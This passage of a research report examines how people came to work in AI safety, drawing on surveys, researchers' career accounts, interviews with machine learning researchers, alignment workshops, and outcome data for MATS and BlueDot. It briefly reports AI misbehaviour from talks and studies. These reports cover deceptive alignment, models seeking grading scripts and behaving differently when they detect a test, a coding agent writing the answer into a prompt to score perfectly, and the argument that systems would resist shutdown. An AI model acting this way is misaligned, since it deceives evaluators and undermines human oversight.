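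Part of the disagreement came from the wording. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could call all of them very promising, while Rethink Priorities asked how high a priority each should be. AE Studio accepted that Rethink Priorities' question and larger sample were a better guide to action on this point, but defended its own sample as large and diverse. It later changed a heading that described effective altruists' views of longtermism as "lukewarm" to describe them as "not collectively aligned". If a survey by open invitation can give such a different picture of effective altruists, it could do the same for alignment researchers, who have no equivalent of the EA Survey for comparison.

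### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys of people in the field have mostly dealt with other subjects. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) describes a survey in which he and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they planned to hire, how candidates could improve their skills and which qualities were hardest to find. The answers show what employers want from newcomers, but not where their existing staff came from.

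*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed researchers in AI safety and ethics. Its background questions covered their main area of research, how often they worked with people in other areas and how many years of experience they had. A question about what first drew them to the subject would have allowed a useful comparison, particularly because researchers in AI ethics often have little to do with effective altruism.

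In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of the Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, described a survey that came closer. It asked 70 people about arguments for AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'", and the organiser offered to share the results privately. But knowing which argument persuaded someone does not show who told them about it, or whether they would have come across it anyway.

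Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey therefore seems to be the latest large survey to ask people in or near the field what led them there. It doesn't cover anyone who joined later, including most of those who have gone through MATS since.

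## How researchers who entered the field describe their path

Unlike a list of four influences, researchers' own accounts of their careers can show which influence came first and what each one changed. The points that matter most here are first contact, whoever or whatever made the next step possible, and commitment, when the person gave something up for the work or made it their main job. In many accounts, someone reads about AI risk and, often years later, a person already in the field helps them enter it.

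### Eleven interviews

*How to become an AI safety researcher* reports its author's interviews with eleven people from different organisations and subfields, held as part of a project at Nonlinear. The author wanted to help readers follow the interviewees into the field, but warns that the eleven are not a random sample and that survivorship bias may affect the results. One interviewee, the social scientist Vael Gates, asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher.

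All eleven were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. Three named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a particularly important influence on their decision to work on AI safety, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours. The author notes that Bostrom's book was one of the main works on the subject when these people became interested, so there were few alternatives. Many had also taken part in a programme for early-career researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

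Eleven out of eleven is striking, but the author does not explain how they found the interviewees, who may have come through the same network. Readers of the post also noticed that nearly all the interviewees had at least started a doctorate, including three who dropped out. One reader looked up research staff online and found that only an eighth of those at Redwood Research, five of eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center had started one. A sample with too many people who started doctorates could easily have too many effective altruists as well.

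An Anthropic employee added that 12 of the company's 24 technical staff had doctorates, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning, though it had since hired two people with machine learning doctorates. The employee thought Anthropic was unusual and did not expect the same to be true elsewhere. Even so, the figures suggest that an organisation could do a lot of alignment research without recruiting established machine learning researchers. Several of the people below learned machine learning because they were already worried about AI.

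### Learning machine learning because of the ideas

During Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science and computer science in parallel, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. He started doing safety research only in 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up. He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. He concluded there that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research, which he still runs.

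For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya asked Hobbhahn which influences had mattered most. He named people he looked up to who already took AI safety seriously, the grants, MATS, and the funders who gave Apollo its starting capital, but not the book. The grants settled his worries about money and a stable career, so that "there was no excuse anymore". His MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start the organisation, and Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He is probably right about Apollo, but he had already been preparing for safety research for years, so he would quite possibly have entered the field without MATS and done something else there.

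Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR, a summer programme where he met people from the community, and at Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group. He still expected to work in finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague".

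In his second year, Nanda had a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. He came away thinking that he had been too perfectionist and could look into the field without first being sure he wanted to spend his life in it. The adviser also put him in touch with people working in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to write to.

When he graduated in 2020, the pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing, and he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on three safety internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI. He thinks his research at the Future of Humanity Institute was close to useless, but the DeepMind internship made the career seem real. Anthropic then hired him, and while working there with Chris Olah as his mentor, he discovered that interpretability suited him. After that, he says, he was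 almost certain to stay in the field.

Ryan Kidd also read Yudkowsky's story and LessWrong at school, but did not expect advanced AI soon. He rediscovered the idea around 2020 through effective altruism, while doing a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland, where he helped run the student group. His interest in catastrophes had begun with climate activism and moved to modelling nuclear winter. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, convinced him that AI was the most pressing of them. He took an online course in AI safety, and two research organisations turned him down. He then joined the MATS pilot and flew to Berkeley for the Icecone workshop, where he met funders and many future colleagues. During the research phase of MATS, he sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme. They invited him to join the team, and he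 has co-led it since late 2022.

When Kidd ranked his influences for Asya, he put the student group first, *The Precipice* second and Icecone third. Yudkowsky's story, his first contact, came fourth. He also listed one of the two failed applications, because applying introduced him to ideas he still uses.

At Harvard, students did much of the recruiting. Adam Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. He then did MATS at Redwood, took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard, and joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining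 hall to talk about existential risk. Older students kept pressing him to apply for things. "It really felt like they believed in me," he says. He now works on alignment at OpenAI.

### Changing direction from another technical career

Daniel Ziegler described his path a few months after joining OpenAI, in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast titled *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had studied computer science at MIT, where he researched formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. He helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Over several years he heard more and more about AI safety through effective altruism. Near the end of his degree he decided to pursue AI safety through a doctorate in machine learning, and Stanford accepted him although he had almost no experience in machine learning.

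Ziegler went on leave after two weeks. He was behind in machine learning and had no research plan that he thought would make much difference. He had also run his genetic data through an online service that reported a rare heart condition, which turned out to be a false alarm. After a couple of months off, he decided to apply for engineering jobs at OpenAI and MIRI. An OpenAI researcher had made a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by trial and error. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two a day, and he reproduced the results of several of them. After six weeks of this preparation, he passed OpenAI's interview. MIRI also made him an offer, but he thought OpenAI's safety team had the more promising approach.

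This researcher's years in effective altruism motivated him to apply. By his account, he also needed a published reading list, a vacancy open to someone without a doctorate, and enough money to spend weeks preparing. He does not mention anyone inviting him.

Catherine Olsson, who appeared in the same interview, spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University, found the work solitary and slow, and left with a master's degree. She wanted to return to software engineering but expected a dull job, perhaps in data science at a company she did not care about. She slightly knew Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who had also been at MIT. When she wrote to ask him about jobs, OpenAI was hiring software engineers.

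Olsson openly includes prestige and good pay among her reasons for going into deep learning, which was on the rise. Many of her friends were also concerned about the long-term effects of AI, and she thought she might as well go where people were discussing them. She noticed only after joining how few people were thinking "extremely seriously about the long term", and she began to steer her career towards the problem. By 2018 she was at Google Brain, working on why image classifiers fail when someone changes the pixels very slightly.

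Ramana Kumar came to the field more slowly. He started reading LessWrong when the site was new, while doing a doctorate in formal verification and theorem proving, and Yudkowsky's essays there introduced him to existential risk and alignment. While looking for ways into alignment research, he applied to a MIRI workshop, where he made many contacts. He began working with Benya Fallenstein, another participant in MIRI's research, on a project that received a grant from the Future of Life Institute. DeepMind, which already knew of him, was then setting up its safety team, and he joined in its second round of hiring.

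Rohin Shah began his doctorate working on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a given specification, and changed subject when he moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. According to the biography that accompanies his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he had become convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. He was also involved in effective altruism, and mentions on the EA Forum that he used to run student groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington. He later wrote a widely read newsletter about alignment and joined DeepMind's safety team. His role in the student groups makes it likely that effective altruism influenced him, but he could just as easily have run them because he was already concerned about AI.

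### A professor of natural language processing

Samuel Bowman's case is the most relevant to claims about recruiting established machine learning researchers, because he was one when he turned to alignment. He had been on NYU's faculty since 2016 and had created datasets that researchers across the field used to test whether models understood language. In 2022 he started the NYU Alignment Research Group with about a dozen researchers.

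In announcing the group at NYU, Bowman gave most weight to what he had seen in his own field. Systems had matched human scores on most of the tests researchers trusted in 2018 or 2019. They also kept acquiring abilities nobody had designed, such as GPT-3's skill at learning a task from a few examples. Serious academics still claimed that language models could not handle negation, though Bowman thought ten minutes with a current model would disprove this. He argued that another decade or so of such progress could produce systems with human-like reasoning and planning, and that nobody would know how to oversee them.

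He expected readers to ask whether this was just effective altruism, and answered "a little, but not really". Giving What We Can, a pledge organisation, had inspired him to donate to charities unconnected with AI. He met effective altruists that way, and they made him aware of some of these ideas, but he thought the movement had "no special claim on them".

The network gave Bowman at least part of his first contact with the field, but by his own account the progress of language models persuaded him. The network also helped afterwards, when some of the group's money came from Open Philanthropy and Bowman was spending a sabbatical at Anthropic. He now works there on technical AI safety, on long-term leave from the university. His website still urges visitors to join Giving What We Can. He gives reasons that his colleagues could check, and he had the expertise to reach them alone, though a sceptic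 could say he plays down the movement's influence because he was writing for academics who distrusted it.

Bowman had changed fields once before. He told Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, that he arrived at Stanford mainly as a phonologist, studying the sounds of language. He had heard a little about neural networks that were starting to learn interesting things from text. Then Richard Socher, one of the researchers behind them, gave a guest lecture in a class, and Bowman realised he might have something to contribute. Chris Potts and Chris Manning, who had worked on the same early results, supervised his thesis. Effective altruism had no part in this, but his path was much like Kidd's or Kumar's in that he heard about an idea from afar, met someone working on it, and found a mentor.

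### How well the pattern holds

| Researcher | First contact | What made the next step possible | Point of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | *Superintelligence*, which someone handed him | A grant, then MATS | Pausing his doctorate |
| Nanda | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | An 80,000 Hours call | Choosing internships over a trading job |
| Kidd | The same story, and LessWrong | A student group and a workshop | Research in Berkeley with MATS |
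| Kumar | LessWrong | A MIRI workshop | Joining DeepMind's safety team |
| Ziegler | Effective altruism | A reading list and an open vacancy | Applying for doctorates in order to work on safety |
| Olsson | Friends who worried about AI | Greg Brockman | After she had joined OpenAI |
| Bowman | Effective altruists he met through charity | Progress in his own field | Starting a research group |

Reading comes early in most of these careers, including at least seven of the eleven in *How to become an AI safety researcher*. But that reading may start with another person's effort to interest the reader, as it did for Hobbhahn and Wu, who were given their books.

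People in the interview study describe being invited into the field less often than reading about it, and they mostly describe asking to join. Justin Shovelain, who had been reading about AI risk since around 2003, wrote to Yudkowsky's institute, joined its fellows programme and gave up his doctorate. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* during a doctorate in AI, worked through a lot of mathematics from a MIRI reading guide, got to know safety researchers on his own initiative and applied to CHAI. Dan Hendrycks is the clearest exception. While he was still at school, Shelly Kagan's book of moral philosophy, *The Limits of Morality*, made him want to work exceptionally hard. During Hendrycks's first year at university, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested that he go into AI, and Hendrycks chose it over a career in quantitative trading.

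Personal encouragement is much more prominent in the 2026 accounts. The network had changed by then. Shovelain had an institute to write to, whereas Wu had older students who noticed him and kept sending him applications. But Asya also asked people which influences had mattered most, which could have led them to name someone.

Some researchers' careers hardly fit the pattern of entering through these networks. Gates was a doctoral student in neuroscience at Berkeley whose interest in computational models of the mind led them to CHAI, where they learned about effective altruism, rationality and AI safety. The account of Ethan Perez's path mentions no recruiter. He took up machine learning after reading 80,000 Hours' suggestion that research in it could do good, then moved towards safety during his doctorate, especially after reading the technical paper *AI Safety via Debate*.

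While studying mathematics, Ondrej Bajgar read a long article on the blog *Wait But Why* that convinced him AI would matter enormously. He taught himself machine learning, though not safety in particular, and got a job at IBM Watson. The job took him to the big AI conferences, where he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast and paying little attention to long-term effects. He then joined a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The machine learning conferences influenced him much as an effective altruism retreat influenced Kaufman.

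The time between reading and research also varies widely. In the comments on her post, Asya says that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting engaged. Hobbhahn took seven years from his first contact, and Nanda at least six. Part of the difference is that Asya seems to count from when people become active, while first contact can be a story read as a teenager, before someone is able to do alignment research.

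### What memory and selection do to the accounts

Ziegler was recalling events from the same year, while Hobbhahn was describing a book he had received more than a decade earlier and judging its importance in light of everything that had happened since. Hobbhahn may have forgotten other things he read that week, or a friend who was just as important. People also remember a scene better than a gradual change. Kaufman remembers the conversation in the hot tub, but he also says he probably wouldn't have considered a career in AI safety without spending time around clever people who planned one, which he did over many evenings.

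The interview study summarizes each career in one paragraph, which leaves out more than a longer account would. Turner's summary attributes his change of mind mostly to the book and omits a conversation that also played a large part. In early 2018, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, asked him why he was still working on molecules, his research subject at the time. Soon afterwards, Turner credited that question with changing the course of his career. With the conversation included, his path looks much more like reading followed by a personal push. Other summaries may leave out similar moments, so the study probably understates how often such pushes happen.

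Some people give modest estimates of how much contact with these networks or support from them changed their careers. Catherine Brewer, who funds AI governance work at Coefficient Giving, guesses that being around friends at Oxford who argued with her about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner, though this also led her to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have entered AI governance eventually without his grant and fellowship, but that they made him useful much faster. Both work on policy, but programmes may also have brought forward technical research careers that were already likely.

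The people who collect these stories generally want more people to enter the field. Wiblin and Harris published a guide by Olsson alongside the interview to help listeners follow the two engineers' path. Wiblin opened the episode by asking listeners to report how 80,000 Hours had changed their careers, because its donors needed to know. The interview inspired the person who wrote the study of eleven researchers. Asya uses her cases to argue that more people should do field-building.

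The accounts also overlap. John Wentworth, one of the eleven interviewees, left a job at a startup in 2018, attended a MIRI summer fellowship and received a grant for independent research. He later mentored Kidd at MATS. Kidd was helping to run MATS when Hobbhahn arrived there and worked out the plan for Apollo. Because the three careers involve the same small group of people and programmes, they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than three unconnected careers would be.

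## Machine learning researchers whom the networks did not recruit

Alignment researchers can say little about why most of their colleagues chose other work. Vael Gates, one of the eleven researchers in the interview study, spoke to those colleagues directly in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks while a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. According to *Interviews*, the website that hosts the transcripts, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations.

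This method reached people whom a funder's contacts would probably never have suggested. But some researchers Gates invited may have declined because the subject did not interest them, and the participants were mostly early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students.

### Two arguments and the replies

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes interviews of 40 to 60 minutes that centred on two arguments. The first was that a very capable system will not pursue exactly the goal its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. As an example, Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, which engineers would struggle to express mathematically. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it, since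 either would hinder its goals.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Many had probably never had to take a position before. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people who had not heard of alignment still found the argument for it valid.

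Some of the doubters expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or to catch any faults in testing. Others thought nobody would give a powerful system such a badly designed objective, or that alignment did not need to be perfect. Several pointed out that humans are not well aligned with each other either. Seventeen people worried more about misuse of AI, and eleven thought other dangers to humanity were greater. About 22% believed AI would never become capable enough for the arguments to matter, most often because they could not see current methods leading there. Because these disagreements are about AI itself, a different tone or a more respected speaker might not have resolved them.

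### Agreeing with the arguments and wanting to work on them

Gates asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined often had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, so interest among all 97 people was probably lower than among the 55.

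Researchers rarely worried about very advanced AI unless they believed it would eventually arrive. Those who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher's papers are cited. Sympathy with the arguments was more common at highly ranked universities. Among 67 academics, its correlation with university rank was −0.37, where 1 is the best rank. Gates compared many pairs of traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns may be chance. Still, the results make it unlikely that only marginal researchers took the arguments seriously.

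Agreeing with the arguments did little to predict whether someone wanted to work on alignment. Gates suspected that people had understood the question as a practical one about whether they were free to take on an alignment project and whether there was one close enough to their existing research. A computer vision researcher could accept both arguments and still not know how to act on them.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. The replies show that one conversation with a well-informed stranger could influence people the networks had not recruited. But the respondents were answering the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison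 group. Gates also found it hard to tell what the new actions were.

### Which introductions researchers preferred

Gates then ran a pilot study with Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, to find out which introductions to AI safety worked best. Gates and Burns, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave about 28 randomly chosen authors from three machine learning conferences eight short texts or talks. Each person rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. The overall order of preference was:

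| Place | Author | Author's background | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | How AI systems change in kind as they grow |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Social scientist | What the interviewed researchers thought |
| 3 | Samuel Bowman | Language-processing professor | Why colleagues should engage with AI safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | OpenAI researcher | Frequent arguments about alignment |
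| 5 | Stuart Russell | Computer science professor | Why misaligned goals are dangerous |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | Directions in alignment research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a funder | Why alignment could be hard |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at a funder | Risk from AI that seeks power |

The participants generally preferred technical material written by machine learning researchers for their peers. In their written comments, several disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns note that effective altruists tend to like the three lowest-ranked texts, and that they themselves think highly of these texts. An organiser who sent a professor their own favourite introduction could therefore easily have chosen badly.

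The exact order is less reliable. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader calculated that the 0.3 gap has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. The same people rated both texts, so a test that paired each person's two scores would have been better, but Gates did not manage to run one. Everyone also received the texts in the same order, and an early one could have affected how they judged the rest.

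In the LessWrong discussion of Gates and Burns's study, several readers argued that the researchers had disliked the message itself, regardless of its style. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith discuss catastrophe at length. Another reader suspected the author's status mattered most and suggested testing this by swapping the names on the texts. Gates agreed that status was important but doubted the experiment would get funding.

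Neither explanation fits every result. Gates is not an AI researcher, and Gates's talk was entirely about alignment and the risks of advanced AI, yet it came second. Christiano had strong technical credentials but came sixth. Participants may have been kinder to Gates's talk because they knew that Gates had organised the study and had not yet paid them, although they freely criticised other parts of the study. The talk may also have done well because it reported the opinions of people like the audience, including their objections.

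The ratings also do not measure persuasion. A researcher might enjoy Steinhardt's posts without changing their work, or keep thinking about Carlsmith's talk long after disliking it. On the EA Forum, one commenter objected to the assumption that the arguments were right and only their framing needed improvement. The commenter thought effective altruists gave too little credit to knowledgeable researchers who had considered the arguments and disagreed.

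### Concern without the vocabulary

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in January 2025, builds on Gates's interviews. Its author, Severin Field, used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, then turned them into statements for other researchers to judge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds were academics.

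Of these respondents, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least about a fifth must therefore have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% (70% among academics) had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract instead describes the 21% as the only respondents who had heard of the term.

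Far more respondents accepted the idea than knew the term, with 51% agreeing that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. They might have met the argument in Russell's writing, in a newspaper or in conversation, or worked it out for themselves. The survey therefore suggests that most machine learning researchers had not read much of the communities' writing. It is weaker evidence about indirect influence, because an argument that began on LessWrong could reach someone who has never visited the site.

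The term "alignment" had become more widely known. In 2022, only 41% of Gates's interviewees had even heard of AI alignment, whereas about 70% of the academics in Field's later survey knew at least a little about the AI alignment problem. People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer Field's email, but the difference is large, and ChatGPT had appeared between the two studies.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three about dangerous technology and one ordinary news article as a control. None clearly changed people's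 opinions. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, and a text that takes under five minutes to read gives little familiarity with a field.

### Recruitment through the profession

Some organisers have approached researchers at the conferences they already attend, most familiarly through workshops attached to the main conferences. A 2022 NeurIPS workshop included papers on safety and alignment, among them a poster by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues about how language models respond to different forms of the same question. Presenting at such a workshop is a normal part of an academic career, and a doctoral student can do it without joining a community or changing jobs.

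In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and NYU organised a separate two-day meeting on alignment in San Francisco. According to *Alignment Workshop talks*, 80 leading machine learning researchers attended. FAR.AI, a Berkeley safety research nonprofit, has continued the series, usually in the same city and week as a big conference, so that researchers going to the conference need only arrive a day or two early. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) reports 149 participants in New Orleans just before NeurIPS, with a talk by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and more than 500 guests at an evening social. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 129 participants before ICML. The San Diego workshop in December 2025 had over 300.

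These meetings are invitation-only, and attendees book one-to-one conversations through an app, as they do at EA Global. But the organisers invite researchers to discuss deception or interpretability as technical subjects, and nobody has to take a position on how to do the most good. *My First AI Safety Workshop* describes the London workshop of March 2026 from the perspective of a newcomer to the field, who found the talks a useful survey but got more from two days of conversations with people who had thought about the problems for longer.

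FAR.AI's *Past Events* lists the workshops and quotes praise from attendees, but gives no figures on how many changed their research afterwards. Attendance is a poor measure of this, because many of the people invited already work on safety at AI companies or nonprofits, and a professor who comes once may just be curious.

Slightly better evidence comes from Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded to help experienced machine learning researchers and engineers move into safety. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 people a week, many of them authors at the main conferences, and offered a free call about the risks, research directions related to the person's own work, and available jobs and funding. Only 2.3% responded. Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, and 52% of them gave feedback immediately afterwards. Arkose reports that 78% of those who gave feedback said the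 call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. They make up about 41% of everyone who had a call.

Arkose's staff had modest ambitions for each call. In an earlier funding appeal, Arkose described speeding up a professor's involvement by one to three months as "a great outcome". It sent people a form after six months, but when a reader asked about career changes and published research, staff cited privacy and gave no specific cases. Arkose then closed because it could not raise enough money. Funders gave little explanation, but one possibility staff considered was that funders worried a clumsy approach would put senior people off.

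These efforts were connected to the two communities. Arkose advertised its work on the EA Forum, and Gates later planned the content of FAR.AI's events, according to the nonprofit's profile, *Vael Gates*. Even if researchers responded better to invitations to conference workshops than to effective altruism retreats, much the same people may have been behind both.

### Whether style or careers kept researchers away

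Some researchers may have stayed out because the networks' style put them off. The reading test supports this explanation, and in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, even some people who had stayed were irritated by rationalist writing. A researcher who expects experimental evidence may stop reading an essay that opens with a thought experiment about superintelligence. The field's publishing habits also made some academics suspicious. But aversion to the networks cannot be the whole explanation, because many of Gates's interviewees had never heard of alignment.

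The other explanation is that these researchers had career reasons to stay out, whoever asked them. An academic who changes subject gives up years of accumulated expertise, and a doctoral student needs a supervisor who can judge the new work. This fits the gap Gates found between agreeing with the arguments and wanting to work on the problem. It also fits the experience of Arkose, whose staff wrote on the crowdfunding site Manifund that offers of "career coaching" did not always suit academics. They said it was often more useful to tell academics that safety was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and money for research.

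Career reasons seem to explain more of why sympathetic researchers didn't move, though people may also give them as a polite way to end a conversation. The two explanations are connected, because an odd reputation makes a subject a worse career choice. The style of the early writing could therefore have deterred people who never read it. To separate the two, someone would have to offer researchers the same funded, publishable project under different names, such as a university's and an effective altruist group's.

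Both explanations also allow for researchers who understood the arguments and were free to act on them, but thought the arguments were wrong. Organisers looking for better ways to recruit can easily miss this group because they tend to blame refusals on poor communication.

### What has changed since the interviews

Some objections from 2022 are harder to defend now. Interviewees asked for examples of the danger in existing systems, and the speakers in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) gave many. Hobbhahn described models that search for the grading scripts during a test and reason about how the evaluators will score them. Signs that a model knew it was being tested rose from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which weakens the argument that testing will catch any problems.

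The career incentives have changed too. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people met alongside ICML in July, with speakers from Princeton, MIT, ETH Zürich, Tsinghua and Fudan. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented research on training models with lie detectors, which had received an honourable mention among ICML's outstanding papers. A doctoral student who works on such a problem can now do alignment research and still build a conventional publication record.

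The career explanation would predict this growth, but better AI systems may also have persuaded people who were never worried about their careers. Gates's interviews and Field's survey came too early to show which mattered more, and their figures probably understate how many machine learning researchers would now consider the work. In Seoul, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT said that even he and the safety field had been slow to take some kinds of AI behaviour seriously. He gave the example of asking a coding agent to improve a prompt for a planning problem. The agent wrote the answer into the prompt, which gave it a perfect score.

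## Where participants ended up and whether the programmes caused it

Many people who complete an AI safety programme later work in the field. It is hard to judge how many would have done so anyway, because the programmes have published a lot about where participants went but very little about similar people who did not take part.

### MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% in independent research. One respondent was doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable.

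The 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents (78%) were working on alignment. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 people who didn't reply were working on it, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news about their careers are probably more likely to answer, so the true share may well be below 78%.

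"Independent research" can also describe both someone with a grant and a promising project and someone who has failed to find a job. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

MATS also asked alumni what difference it had made, and 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who could not rule it out. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, but 30% of alumni said they would have taken part unpaid. People that keen might have found another way into the field, although they may have been keen because they expected MATS to help them so much. A few respondents described drawbacks.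 One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, and another left feeling that they did not belong in the AI safety community.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, mostly from recent cohorts. In a breakdown of 106 responses, 83–100% of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation and 50–100% worked at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models, so many people must be counted in both groups. The written summary of the same data gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50–80% or more, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. MATS treats the survey as an "upper-bound" on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

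When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV or a reference may only help one applicant get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have got.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of about £440 each. BlueDot judged from their CVs and application forms that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. Two years later, staff looked up all 342 online, sent them a survey, and counted 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety. That is 36% of the group, though BlueDot reports 37%.

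BlueDot divided the increase of 105 people into two groups. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. BlueDot says it helped these people find suitable jobs sooner and do them better.

The apparent effect of the course depends heavily on which people count:

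| People counted | Number | Share of the 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| The increase since the start of the course | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Those with no stated interest beforehand | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

The first row includes 18 people who were in the field before the course began. The second attributes every later entry to BlueDot, although most of those people had already planned to enter the field. The third is closest to the number of people the course redirected, but it is still uncertain. Some of the 20 had not done any career planning, and anyone who applies for a course on alignment must already be a little curious about it. ChatGPT also came out that November and made the subject far better known, so some of them might have become interested anyway.

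In 2022 BlueDot did not track who attended the sessions or did the reading, so some of the 342 may have barely taken part, and the course may have had little effect on some of the 123.

Leaving out the 85 would understate the course's effect if it saved them time. If it brought each of them into the field six months sooner, they would contribute an extra 42.5 years of work. If 11 of the other 20 would never have entered the field without it, and each stayed for ten years, they would contribute 110 years, and redirecting people would matter much more than speeding people up. But someone who thinks that only the next three years will affect how AI turns out would count just 33 years for the 11, and would put more weight on speeding people up.

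BlueDot compared what participants did with what they had planned to do. It could also have looked up the careers of the 108 applicants it rejected, but rejected applicants make a poor comparison group, as they do for 80,000 Hours' advising.

### A randomised trial of careers calls

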